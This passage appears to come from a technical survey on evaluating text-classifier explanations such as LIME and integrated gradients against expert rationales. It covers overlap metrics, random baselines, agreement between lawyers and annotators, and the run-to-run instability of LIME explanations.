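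Precision is the share of LIME's words that the expert marked (2/4), and recall is the share of the expert's words that LIME found (also 2/4). Token F1 combines them, where a token is a word or a piece of a word:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.50

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Here that is 2/6, or 0.33. For a single text, F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so both scores rank explanations in the same order, but IoU is lower than F1 unless the sets are identical or share no words.

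The IOU-F1 score in ERASER compares spans, which are unbroken runs of words. A span from the explanation counts as a match if its IoU with one of the expert's spans is more than 0.5, and IOU-F1 is the F1 score computed from these matches. The expert's marks form two spans, words 2–3 and words 7–8, while LIME's top four words form four spans of one word each. Words 3 and 7 each cover exactly half of an expert span, so neither matches and IOU-F1 is 0. If a program counted an IoU of exactly 0.5 as a match, precision would be 2/4, recall 2/2 and IOU-F1 0.67.

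Average precision uses the whole ranking. Go down LIME's list and, at each word that the expert marked, note the precision so far. The expert's words are at ranks 1, 2, 5 and 8, which gives

(1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5 + 4/8) / 4 = 0.775

Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of this number over all texts in a dataset. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is a closely related score. The curve plots precision against recall as the cut moves down the ranking. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) computes the area as a sum of rectangles, which equals average precision. The code of ferret, an open-source toolkit for evaluating explanations, instead joins the points with straight lines, which gives 0.754 for this text.

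Precision at k is the precision of the top k items. Experts mark much more in some texts than in others, so Chalkidis and colleagues set k for each case to the number of paragraphs the lawyer marked. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, call this score precision@Oracle. With k = 4 it is 0.50 here. The score equals F1 when the explanation and the rationale are the same length.

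Finally, Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

LIME and the expert agree on six of the ten words, two that both select and four that both leave out, so the observed agreement p_o is 0.60. Each selects 40% of the words, so the agreement expected by chance is p_e = 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. Kappa is then 0.08/0.48, or 0.17.

| Score | LIME | Average for random choices |
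|---|---|---|
| Token F1, top four words | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Precision at k, with k = 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Intersection over union, top four words | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Average precision | 0.775 | 0.53 |
| Cohen's kappa, top four words | 0.17 | 0 |

All the numbers in the middle column describe the same explanation, so a score of 0.775 in one paper does not necessarily mean better agreement than 0.17 in another.

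Random picking has an expected precision of 0.40 because the expert marked four of the ten words. About 55% of random four-word picks would include at least two of the expert's words, so an F1 of 0.50 on this text is hardly evidence of agreement. The average precision of 0.775 is stronger evidence, since only 8% of random rankings would reach it. LIME scored this high because it ranked two of the expert's words first and second.

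The choice of score can also change which method looks best. One of the networks that DeYoung and colleagues tested picks out words from a text and classifies the text from those words alone. On film reviews, training it on human rationales raised its IOU-F1 from 0.012 to 0.124 but lowered its token F1 from 0.322 to 0.285. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, found a larger reversal with a hate-speech classifier whose attention weights served as the explanation. They trained it once on the words that most annotators had marked and once on the words that at least one annotator had marked. The second version had a higher IOU-F1 (0.495 against 0.141) but a lower AUPRC (0.239 against 0.745).

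### How much agreement to expect by chance

DeYoung and colleagues scored LIME on all seven of their datasets and compared it with random word scores. These are the AUPRC results from 2019:

| Dataset | Task | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | find the effect reported in a clinical trial | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| BoolQ | answer yes-or-no questions | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Movie Reviews | positive or negative | 0.280 | 0.259 |
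| FEVER | check a claim | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| MultiRC | judge answers about a passage | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| CoS-E | common-sense multiple choice | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| e-SNLI | does one sentence follow from another? | 0.513 | 0.357 |

LIME scored highest on CoS-E but did worse than chance there, whereas its much lower score on FEVER (0.291) was better than chance. On Evidence Inference, for which doctors marked the comprehensive rationales, LIME was no better than chance. That result may be weak evidence about LIME, because the classifier was poor (F1 of 0.43) and the articles average nearly 4,800 tokens, which is a lot of text to cover with random deletions.

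The chance level mostly depends on how much of the text people marked. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, measured the MAP of random rankings on three datasets. It was 0.573 for tweets, where people had marked about half of the words; 0.297 for e-SNLI, where they had marked about a fifth; and 0.079 for film reviews, where they had marked 7%. LIME's explanations of a BERT-based classifier scored 0.745, 0.465 and 0.127 respectively.

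Even with the baselines, it isn't clear on which dataset LIME did best. Its score was 1.6 times the random score on film reviews and 1.3 times on tweets, but it covered 40% of the distance from the random score to a perfect one on tweets and 5% on film reviews. It is therefore better to publish the baseline itself than only a corrected score.

A random ranking may also be too easy to beat. Atanasova and colleagues computed explanations for untrained networks with random weights. LIME's explanations of untrained BERT scored about the same as random rankings. But for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads the words in order, a simple gradient method reached a MAP of 0.411 on e-SNLI when the network was untrained and 0.502 when it was trained. More than half of the method's lead over random ranking therefore did not depend on what the classifier had learned.

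Random baselines can differ even between two samples of the same kind of document. Santosh and colleagues had an expert mark relevant paragraphs in two sets of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Picking paragraphs at random gave a precision@Oracle of 38.7% on the validation cases and 28.2% on the test cases. Their best classifier scored 34.5% on the test cases, which is above the random baseline for those cases but below the one for the validation cases. Their ordinary classifier beat the random baseline on the test cases by only 1.5 points, with standard errors of about 3 points.

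Scores are easier to compare when researchers use the same texts, marks and formula. Chalkidis and colleagues, and later Santosh and colleagues, predicted which articles of the human-rights convention an applicant had invoked, and both scored their explanations on the 50 cases marked by the lawyer. Random selection scored 35% in the first study and 37% in the second. The best network in the first study, which selects paragraphs before classifying the case, scored 53.6%. In the second study, integrated gradients applied to an ordinary classifier scored 39.1%. This suggests that building the selection into the classifier helps, although the two networks also differed in other ways.

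More recent methods have not closed the gap between explanations and human rationales. *Learning to Explain* (2026) compared thirteen established methods by token F1, and the best of them reached 0.356 on a test of grammatical acceptability and 0.350 on film-review sentences. A new method, ExpNet, scored higher, at 0.468 and 0.398. But ExpNet is trained on human rationales to choose which words to highlight, so a high overlap is even weaker evidence than usual about what the classifier used.

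### Choices that change the score

Researchers have to make several decisions before they can compute any of these numbers, and papers do not always report them.

The most obvious one is where to cut the ranking. In the ten-word example, the cut matters a great deal:

| Words highlighted | Token F1 | Intersection over union | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Top 4 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
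| Top 5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| All 10 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0 |

Highlighting the entire text gets a higher F1 than LIME's top four. Kappa is the only score in this table that shows this "explanation" contains no information. Reporting results at several cutoffs is a sensible precaution. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) does this for 2,446 medical reports, using the top 10%, 5% and 2% of words by attention score.

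Scores also differ because teams treat negative weights differently. Suppose word 9 is in fourth place because its weight is large but negative. Ranking words by the absolute value of their weights keeps it there, but setting negative weights to zero first, an option in ferret, moves word 2 up to fourth place and raises F1 from 0.50 to 0.75. Dropping negative weights makes sense if the expert marked only reasons for the label, as experts are usually asked to do. Santosh and colleagues dropped them when predicting which articles an applicant had invoked, but kept them when predicting violations, because evidence against a violation is also of legal interest.

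Experts tend to mark whole phrases, including words like "of" and "the", which LIME is unlikely to score highly. If word 8 is one of these stop words and the researchers remove it before scoring, the expert's rationale has three words, two of which are in LIME's top three, and F1 rises from 0.50 to 0.67. Repeated words cause a similar problem. By default, LIME gives one score to all occurrences of a word, so if "detention" appears thirty times in a judgment and the lawyer marks it in two places, LIME either misses both or highlights the other 28 as well.

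BERT and similar models split rare words into pieces, and methods such as integrated gradients score each piece, so researchers have to combine these scores into one score per word. If "decomposition" is split into two pieces scored 0.3 and −0.1, the word gets 0.3 by taking the maximum, 0.2 by adding and 0.1 by averaging. Atanasova and colleagues found that a similar choice, how to reduce the many gradient values for each token to one score, could matter more than the choice of method. For BERT on e-SNLI, one gradient method had a mean average precision (MAP) of 0.624 when they used the L2 norm of the values and 0.356 when they used the average.

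Measured agreement also depends on the unit of comparison. If researchers compare paragraphs, an explanation that picks the right paragraph because of the wrong words gets a perfect score. To turn word scores into paragraph scores, Santosh and colleagues added up the squares of the word scores and divided by the square root of the number of tokens. This only partly corrects for length, since a paragraph four times as long as another with equally strong words still gets twice the score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) instead measures whether explanations connect the same parts of two sentences as people do. On one dataset, its span-based explanations reached at most 57% agreement on these connections but up to 78% on individual tokens. Its random baseline highlights as many tokens on average as the real explanations, so a method can't beat chance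 simply by highlighting more.

Researchers also have to decide which label to explain when the classifier is wrong. Atanasova and colleagues always explained the correct label. This makes the comparison fair, because people marked the rationale for that label, but it means using LIME to find evidence for a label the classifier rejected. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) explains the predicted label instead, because nobody knows the correct one when a classifier is in use. The overlap may then be low because the prediction is wrong, even if the explanation is faithful. Reporting overlap separately for right and wrong predictions would keep classifier errors from being mistaken for unfaithful explanations.

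### Vulnerability in human-rights cases

*VECHR* (Xu, Staufer and colleagues, 2023) applied this design to a task that requires legal expertise. The European Court of Human Rights sometimes gives extra protection to vulnerable applicants, such as detainees, children or asylum seekers. The classifiers predicted from the facts of a case which of seven types of vulnerability, if any, the Court had relied on. The main dataset has 788 cases about the prohibition of torture, with labels from a legal scholar's earlier study.

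For 40 of the cases, a researcher who had worked as a lawyer at the Court marked the passages that indicated each type of vulnerability. Half of these cases came from the validation set and half from the test set. In each half, the team first chose one case for each type and then added 13 at random, so rare types make up a larger share of the sample than of the full dataset. The facts of a case averaged about 3,000 words, and the passages marked for one type of vulnerability averaged 630 words in total.

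Xu and colleagues explained five classifiers with integrated gradients, not LIME. They scored each word by its highest-scoring piece and used a threshold to decide which words counted as highlighted. They then computed Cohen's kappa between the highlighted words and the lawyer's marks, averaged over the test cases.

| Classifier | Most text it can read | Classification F1 (micro) | Kappa (± standard error) |
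|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 25% | −0.11 ± 0.02 |
| BERT | 512 tokens | 42% | 0.02 ± 0.06 |
| CaselawBERT | 512 tokens | 45% | 0.04 ± 0.08 |
| LegalBERT | 512 tokens | 42% | 0.04 ± 0.07 |
| Longformer | 4,096 tokens | 46% | 0.11 ± 0.11 |
| Hierarchical LegalBERT | many 512-token blocks | 45% | 0.10 ± 0.08 |

Agreement was very low. None of the five kappas is as much as two standard errors above zero, so the data don't show that any classifier agreed with the lawyer more than chance would predict. Zero is a safer comparison than the random baseline, which all five kappas exceed. Kappa already corrects for chance, so random marks should average about 0, but the baseline's kappa was −0.11, more than five standard errors lower.

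Xu and colleagues observe that the classifiers with better predictions also tended to agree more with the lawyer. The differences in agreement may also be due to how much text the classifiers could read. The lawyer read all the facts, whereas three of the classifiers saw only the first 512 tokens, about a sixth of an average case at most. If the lawyer's marks were spread evenly through the case, a classifier that highlighted exactly the marked words in the part it read and nothing else would still have a kappa of only about 0.25 over the whole case. Xu and colleagues do not state whether they scored the whole case or only the part that each classifier read.

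The low scores are also less surprising because the classifiers did badly at the task itself. If a classifier cannot identify the vulnerability, there is no reason to expect a faithful explanation of it to match a lawyer's. Low overlap in this study may therefore reflect poor classifiers, a poor explanation method or a badly chosen threshold, and kappa alone cannot show which.

Results on cases from the same court have not improved much since. In 2026, Namazov and colleagues trained a version of LegalBERT to predict whether the Court had found a violation, and used two newer methods to extract passages from ten cases. One legal expert marked passages in the same cases, and another judged all three sets. The extracted passages did well on automated tests of faithfulness but differed substantially from the reasons legal experts would give.

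In *VECHR*, only one lawyer marked each case, so the kappa a second lawyer would have reached is unknown. A kappa of 0.11 would be much closer to human agreement if the second lawyer had scored 0.3 than if they had scored 0.8.

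## How far experts agree with one another

In a study that shares four authors with *VECHR*, two lawyers marked the same human-rights cases for a related task. Their average kappa was only 0.24.

### The RaVE dataset

Two legal experts annotated RaVE, the dataset in *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023). One was a former case lawyer at the European Court of Human Rights, and the other was a visiting professor of law who had spent three months there as a trainee. Both also co-wrote the paper. They practiced on ten cases, which the team used to refine the guidelines, and then marked another 40.

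Applicants often claim that a state has violated several articles of the human-rights convention, so the lawyers marked a separate rationale for each article, giving 76 case-article pairs. They knew which articles the applicant had invoked, but had to predict whether the Court had found a violation and highlight the facts behind their prediction. In earlier datasets, experts marked facts that supported a violation whether or not they would have found one themselves.

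The facts of a case averaged 2,764 words, of which the case lawyer marked 485 per pair and the professor 373. Xu and colleagues ignored marks on stop words and computed kappa word by word for each pair. The results ranged from −0.03 to 0.56:

| Kappa between the lawyers | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | 3 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 22 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 38 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 13 |

An average of 0.24 means that two lawyers marking rationales of average length in a case of average length would have about 150 marked words in common, including stop words, compared with 65 if they had marked words at random. They would make the same decision about 80% of the words, but mostly because both leave most of the text unmarked.

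The average is also harder to interpret because the case lawyer found nothing relevant for six pairs, and the professor found nothing for three of those six. Kappa is 0 when only one person marks nothing, and undefined (0/0) when both do, even though they agree completely. The paper does not explain how the team scored these pairs. If all six counted as 0, the other 70 would average 0.26, so the six have little effect on the overall average.

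### When the lawyers agreed more or less

The team tested seven factors that they expected to go with lower agreement. Six of them divide the pairs into two groups:

| Factor | Mean kappa if absent | Mean kappa if present | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Court's database omits the allegation | 0.278 | 0.086 | 0.000008 |
| The pair concerns Article 6 | 0.260 | 0.150 | 0.020 |
| The judges were split | 0.218 | 0.344 | 0.002 |
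| The lawyers predicted different outcomes | 0.225 | 0.341 | 0.038 |
| The Court lists it as a key case | 0.242 | 0.249 | 0.856 |
| The lawyers differed in whether they knew the case | 0.239 | 0.260 | 0.651 |

The largest effect came from missing information about the allegation. The Court's database tends to list only an applicant's main allegations. The team found such gaps in about a quarter of the cases and filled them in by hand, but the lawyers still did not know which allegations were main and which subsidiary, which they said affected how they read a case. Article 6, the right to a fair trial, caused a similar problem because it has many parts, and the lawyers did not know which part the applicant had invoked.

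The seventh factor was the number of paragraphs in the facts. Experts agreed less on longer texts, but the correlation was weak (−0.27), so length accounts for only about 7% of the variation in agreement.

Surprisingly, the lawyers agreed more on the relevant words when they predicted different outcomes. The paper describes the coding of this factor in two opposite ways, so this reading is inferred from the averages. With an overall mean of 0.24, the group that averaged 0.341 can contain only about ten of the 76 pairs, and two lawyers answering a yes-or-no question would hardly give the same answer that rarely. The lawyers suggested that they may have picked the same facts and interpreted them differently. For example, both might mark a two-year gap in an investigation, while only one considers it excessive.

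The experts also agreed more with one another when the judges had been split. Xu and colleagues suggest that the law may have settled since those judgments. That seems unlikely, since the cases date from 2019 to 2022 and the paper from 2023. Perhaps hard cases tend to depend on a few facts that any lawyer would recognize as important, which would explain both results.

A p-value of 0.038 is weak evidence when seven tests were run, and the pairs are not fully independent because several can come from the same case. Only the results for omitted allegations and split judges would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. Still, the two clearest causes of disagreement that the lawyers named, missing allegations and the many parts of Article 6, are faults in the instructions that researchers could fix.

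A different dataset supports this. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) describes a collection of news articles in which two annotators looked for 11 signs of forced labor, as defined by the International Labour Organization. On the 100 articles that both annotated, their rationales had an intersection over union of 0.73. In the average RaVE case above, 150 shared words would give only about 0.22. Clear definitions probably explain part of the difference, but news articles are also shorter and easier to follow than the facts of a court case.

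### Classifiers compared with each lawyer

Xu and colleagues trained six classifiers to predict violations, combining each of three versions of BERT with two architectures. One architecture reads only the facts, and the other also reads the text of the article. As in *VECHR*, they explained the predictions using integrated gradients with a threshold. The table gives kappa on its usual scale, whereas the paper multiplies it by 100.

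| Classifier | Kappa with the case lawyer | Kappa with the professor | Classification F1 (micro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, facts only | 0.115 | 0.092 | 65.5% |
| LegalBERT, facts only | 0.114 | 0.092 | 66.0% |
| CaselawBERT, facts only | 0.116 | 0.094 | 65.8% |
| BERT, facts and article | 0.118 | 0.096 | 74.4% |
| LegalBERT, facts and article | 0.115 | 0.093 | 74.6% |
| CaselawBERT, facts and article | 0.118 | 0.098 | 74.5% |

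All of these kappas are about three standard errors above zero, so the explanations match the lawyers better than chance would, unlike those in *VECHR*. These explanations agree with the lawyers a little under half as much as the lawyers agree with each other. Scores are slightly higher with the case lawyer, which Xu and colleagues think may be because her rationales are longer.

Adding the article to the classifiers' input raised F1 by more than eight points but kappa by at most 0.004, a small fraction of its standard error. Xu and colleagues conclude that the classifiers may be right for the wrong reasons. That is possible, but the six almost identical kappas also suggest that something the classifiers share limits kappa. Integrated gradients and the threshold are the obvious candidates, and testing another explanation method on the same classifiers would have helped identify the cause.

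Newer language models come somewhat closer to the level of agreement between people, at least on a different task. Brandl and Eberle had three annotators, who were not climate experts, mark the passages that supported or contradicted claims about climate change. The annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.36. Brandl and Eberle also asked four open language models to pick out such passages, and compared their choices with the annotators' combined marks. The best model, Gemma3, had a kappa of 0.24, and the others had 0.12 to 0.18. The models' scores cover only statements they had classified correctly, which probably raises the scores. The models were also explaining their own classifications on request, which is quite different from what LIME does.

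### Agreement when experts judge explanations

Experts may agree more closely when they judge an explanation than when they mark a text from scratch. While developing guidelines for their study of court cases, Namazov and colleagues had four legal experts decide whether each extracted fragment supported the finding of a violation. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa, but suitable for more than two raters), was 0.73 for one extraction method and 0.53 for the other.

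This was an easier task, because many of the fragments were broken snippets that no lawyer would accept. The experts rejected 92% of the fragments from one method and 95% from the other, and they had already settled many differences while working through pilot cases. The team dropped this question from the main study, where a single expert judged all the fragments from a case together, so there is no measure of how far another expert would have agreed with the published verdicts.

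### Keeping the differences between annotators

Researchers usually merge several annotators' rationales into one before scoring an explanation, which discards the disagreement between annotators. Muscato and colleagues tested alternatives to merging on two hate-speech datasets. HateXplain has 20,000 English posts, each marked by three non-expert annotators. HateBRXplain has 7,000 Portuguese comments about Brazilian politicians, each marked by two experts. Krippendorff's alpha for the rationales was 0.49 among the non-experts and 0.62 between the experts.

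A "hard" rationale contains the words that most annotators marked. A "soft" rationale gives each word the share of annotators who marked it, so a word that two out of three marked gets 0.67. The measures divide in the same way: IOU-F1 and token F1 are hard, and AUPRC is soft. The team trained the attention weights that serve as explanations to resemble the human rationales. These are the results for one training method:

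| Rationales used in training | HateXplain: IOU-F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | HateBRXplain: IOU-F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (hard) | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| Any annotator | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| Randomly sampled words | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.373 | 0.535 | 0.694 |
| Shares (soft) | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 |

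On HateXplain, the version trained on soft rationales ranks first by token F1 and AUPRC but third by IOU-F1. The version trained on randomly sampled words ranks first by IOU-F1, which is a good reason not to rely on that measure alone. On HateBRXplain, the version trained on hard rationales ranks first by all three measures.

Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer rationales score better on both kinds of measure, but their results only partly support this. Keeping the differences between annotators seems to have helped where they disagreed a lot and hurt where they mostly agreed. Each result comes from training with one fixed random seed, so gaps of 0.02 or 0.03 may not be reproducible.

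The three annotators of one post marked six, eight and five words. The classifier trained on hard rationales highlighted the six words that at least two of them had marked, while the one trained on soft rationales highlighted all nine words that anyone had marked. The second classifier and one annotator labelled the post "offensive", while the first classifier and the other two annotators labelled it "hate speech". Neither explanation is obviously wrong, and which scores higher depends on how one combines the annotators' marks.

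### Is agreement between experts a ceiling?

Many researchers treat agreement between annotators as the highest score a machine could reach. On this view, if the agreement between two lawyers is only 0.24, one can't expect an explanation to score higher.

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, found six papers on language software that explicitly state that agreement between annotators sets an upper limit on machine performance. None of the six cited a source for this. Boguslav and Cohen also found 20 systems that had exceeded the limit. Some of these comparisons are loose, since a system's F1 and the annotators' kappa are different measures, but systems have exceeded the limit even when the measure is the same.

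An explanation that always matches the majority of experts can agree with individual experts more often than they agree with each other. If 70% of experts would mark a certain word, two experts chosen at random make the same decision about it with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while an explanation that highlights the word agrees with a random expert with probability 0.70.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulated labels to show that a classifier can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two artificial annotators labeled items with some randomness, and a simple classifier learned from their labels. The annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.16, but the classifier's kappa with them was about 0.35. The classifier's kappa was also higher than the annotators' in 46 of 54 more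 complicated settings. The gap grew when the annotators had different thresholds, because the classifier learned a compromise between them. The classifier's kappa was lower mainly when the annotators used information that it didn't have.

A higher limit does hold if each expert's marks reflect a shared judgement plus independent noise. An explanation's expected agreement with one expert can then be at most about the square root of the experts' agreement with each other. In the simulation this limit is √0.16 = 0.40, just above the classifier's 0.35. For RaVE it is √0.24, or about 0.49. The classifiers' 0.12 is only about a quarter of this rough limit, although it is half of the lawyers' agreement with each other.

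Agreement with a consensus can be higher than agreement between individuals, because merging several people's marks removes some of the noise. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) gives an example from image grading. Four people had an average kappa of 0.53 with each other, while an automatic judge had a kappa of 0.73 with their majority verdict. But the judge's kappa with each person was between 0.53 and 0.58, so it was roughly as good as another human grader.

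The same thing happens with highlighted words. In the hate-speech post above, the annotators' highlights have an average token F1 of 0.75 with one another, while the six words that most of them highlighted have an average F1 of 0.87 with the annotators' highlights. Across HateXplain, the annotators' mean intersection over union was 0.35, which corresponds to a token F1 of at most 0.52, and the classifier trained on hard rationales reached 0.65. On HateBRXplain, the experts' mean intersection over union was 0.67, which corresponds to a token F1 of at most 0.80, and the best classifier reached 0.745.

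In these text examples, every machine that beat human agreement had been trained on human annotations. LIME and integrated gradients have no such training, and the classifier they describe may not use the words a lawyer would, so there is no particular reason to expect their scores to come near either limit. Low agreement between experts makes a low score harder to interpret, and the two tend to occur together. Agreement between annotators was positively correlated with the machine's score both in Richie and colleagues' simulations and in the systems that Boguslav and Cohen reviewed.

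### What a study should report

A study should have at least two experts mark the same texts separately. It should report the experts' agreement with each other and each expert's agreement with the explanations, using the same measure throughout. For RaVE, agreement was 0.24 between the lawyers, about 0.12 between the explanations and the case lawyer, and about 0.09 between the explanations and the professor.

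Reporting only a score against merged marks loses information, especially with two experts, since there is no majority when they disagree. In the average RaVE case, about 150 words were marked by both lawyers and about 700 by at least one. An explanation could score well against one set and badly against the other. Merging can also hide that an explanation matches some groups of people better than others.

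*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends reporting confidence intervals and examining where annotators disagree. Xu and colleagues examine the disagreements unusually well, but they give standard errors only for the classifiers. The spread of the lawyers' 76 kappas implies a standard error of about 0.02 for their mean, which accounts for variation between cases but not between lawyers. With only two lawyers, nobody can tell whether a third would have agreed with either of them.

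Having one expert mark some of the texts again a few weeks later would also help. If the lawyer's two attempts also had a kappa of about 0.24, the disagreement in RaVE would be mostly inconsistency, and averaging more marks would reduce it. If they had a kappa of 0.8, the disagreement would mean that the two lawyers have different views about which facts matter.

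## How much explanations vary between runs and between methods

LIME deletes words at random, so two runs on the same text and classifier can highlight different words, and an expert may accept one explanation and reject the other. Other methods, such as SHAP, may highlight different words from LIME. A score for agreement with experts therefore depends partly on which run and which method the researchers used.

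### Where LIME's variation comes from

Each run of LIME uses a new random set of altered copies of the text, so its weights have some random error. This error affects the explanations of some texts more than others. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on each of several newsgroup posts. For one post, which a classifier had to assign to electronics or cryptography, every run chose the same three words ("crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom"). For a post from the groups on Christianity and atheism, the chosen words varied between runs, and many of the frequently chosen words were uninformative.

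The list of top words is unstable when their weights are close. Suppose two words have true weights of 0.05 and 0.04, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The weaker word will then rank higher in about 24% of runs. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so using four times as many would halve it and reduce the 24% to 8%. In the chemistry abstract about the decomposing compound, the top word's weight was only 0.03, so small errors could reorder the list. *Green LIME* (2025) points out that a word with a weight near zero can even count for the label in one run and against it in another.

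The kernel width affects the size of the error because copies with tiny weights contribute almost nothing to the fit. With the default width of 0.25 for text, 5,000 copies are equivalent to roughly 3,300 equally weighted ones. With a width of 0.1, they are equivalent to about 1,600, and the copies with the most weight contain fewer deletions, which gives the fit less information.

The problem is much worse for images. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) compared runs using the Jaccard index (intersection over union), which is the number of features in both top lists divided by the number in at least one. For the top 20 image regions, it averaged only about 0.4 between runs at the default width, even with more than 2,000 copies. This figure doesn't apply to text, because in the image version they analyzed, a copy missing half of 20 regions gets a weight of about 10^-70, while a text missing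 half of its words gets 0.50.

Changing the width also changes what LIME estimates, which is why the word "came" had a negative weight at one width and a positive weight at another. Repeating the explanation at a single width cannot show this effect.

The number of words reported also affects how much explanations vary. If the tenth and eleventh words have nearly equal weights, which of them the expert sees in a ten-word explanation depends on chance. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) note in *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation* that LIME also fits a new model for each requested number of words. A five-word explanation therefore need not match the first five words of a ten-word one.

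### More samples and small edits

Using BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT as classifiers, Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, varied the number of altered copies from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared each explanation with the one from 5,000 copies. The average similarity was 82% for short texts labeled for gender bias (11 tokens on average), 84% for descriptions of symptoms (29 tokens) and 71.5% for film reviews (230 tokens). For film reviews, small changes in the number of copies altered the explanations a lot below about 4,000 copies, and less above that.

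They then used their program, XAIFooler, to test how much small edits could change an explanation. It replaces a few words with near-synonyms, choosing the replacements that change LIME's ranking most. It must preserve the classifier's prediction and the text's approximate meaning, and it may not replace the top-ranked words. The table shows how many of the top words stayed at the top, averaged over the three classifiers.

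| Texts | Top words counted | LIME rerun on the same text | After random replacements | After XAIFooler's replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | 2 | 90% | 75% | 73% |
| Symptoms | 3 | 83% | 81% | 71% |
| Film reviews | 5 | 83% | 81% | 73% |

Running LIME again on the same film reviews replaced 17% of the top five words, and XAIFooler's edits raised this to 27%. More than half of the apparent effect of the edits therefore came from LIME's own variation, so a study of edits needs a baseline with no edits. Replacing words at random had little effect on explanations of the two longer kinds of text. It had a much larger effect on explanations of the gender-bias texts, probably because changing up to three words is a large edit to an 11-word text.

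XAIFooler's results are close to a worst case, since it searches for harmful edits. The edited texts also read less naturally, as measured by a language model, though individual edits can look harmless. In one patient's description, changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved the word "joint" (in "joint pain") from third place to eleventh in the explanation, while the predicted diagnosis stayed the same. A doctor who saw only the top five words would have judged two quite different explanations.

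Explanations of BERT still look fragile in more recent work. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how explanations change after edits such as typos, deleted words and reordered words. On 180 short film-review cases, LIME's top word changed 74% of the time and occlusion's 59%. Occlusion involves no random sampling, so some of the difference may come from LIME's variation between runs.

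With occlusion, explanations were much steadier for larger language models. The top word changed in 12.5% of cases on average across three datasets, compared with 47% for BERT and RoBERTa. This could partly be because the team broke ties by always choosing the leftmost word. If a very confident model gives nearly the same probability whichever word is missing, many words may tie for first place, and this rule would make the explanation look steady. The team did not run LIME on the larger models.

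### Long and messy clinical notes

Hospital notes are often longer than film reviews and contain abbreviations, numbers and sentence fragments. Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, trained a classifier on discharge summaries of 467 patients with kidney stones to predict whether each stayed in hospital longer than the median. The summaries were from hundreds to over a thousand tokens long.

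In one study, the most frequent words in LIME's top ten lists for 20 medical summaries included "no", "and", "Your", numbers and underscores, as well as medical words like "pain" and "ureteral". Vo and colleagues found a similar pattern outside medicine, with stop words and punctuation making up between 29% and 38% of LIME's top ten on news articles, film reviews and social media posts.

Miok and colleagues show that removing words such as "No" and "Your" makes the list look more medical, but it could also hide something important. "No" can reverse the meaning of a symptom. "Your" probably comes from the instructions to the patient, which might be longer after a complicated stay. If the classifier relies on "Your" for that reason, it is using a shortcut, and removing the word would make an expert more likely to approve of the explanation.

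The team deleted words one at a time in the order LIME ranked them. The first one or two deletions usually caused a sharp drop in the classifier's confidence, while deletions after the third or fourth changed it little. The lower places in a top-ten list may therefore go to words with small and similar weights, which are the most likely to change between runs. The paper lists instability among LIME's problems but does not measure it by repeating explanations.

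Multi-word medical terms create more near-ties. If a classifier responds to "chronic kidney disease" only when all three words are present, LIME will give them similar weights, and a cutoff that falls between them may show the expert "chronic" without "kidney". Deletion can also break up abbreviations. In one altered copy of an invented note, "CK-MB", a blood test for heart damage, became "CK-".

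That note described a woman with chest pain. Miok and colleagues made 500 altered copies, and the classifier gave 86 (17%) a probability above 0.75 of a long stay. One of these began "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes" and was barely readable. LIME fits its weights to the classifier's outputs on texts like this, which are unlike anything in the training data, so the weights may reflect how the classifier handles broken sentences.

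However, two problems weaken the demonstration. The paper does not give the classifier's output for the intact note, so it isn't clear whether the deletions made the classifier too confident. The intact note also mentions no kidney stones, which makes it unusual for a classifier trained on kidney-stone patients.

### How far attribution methods agree

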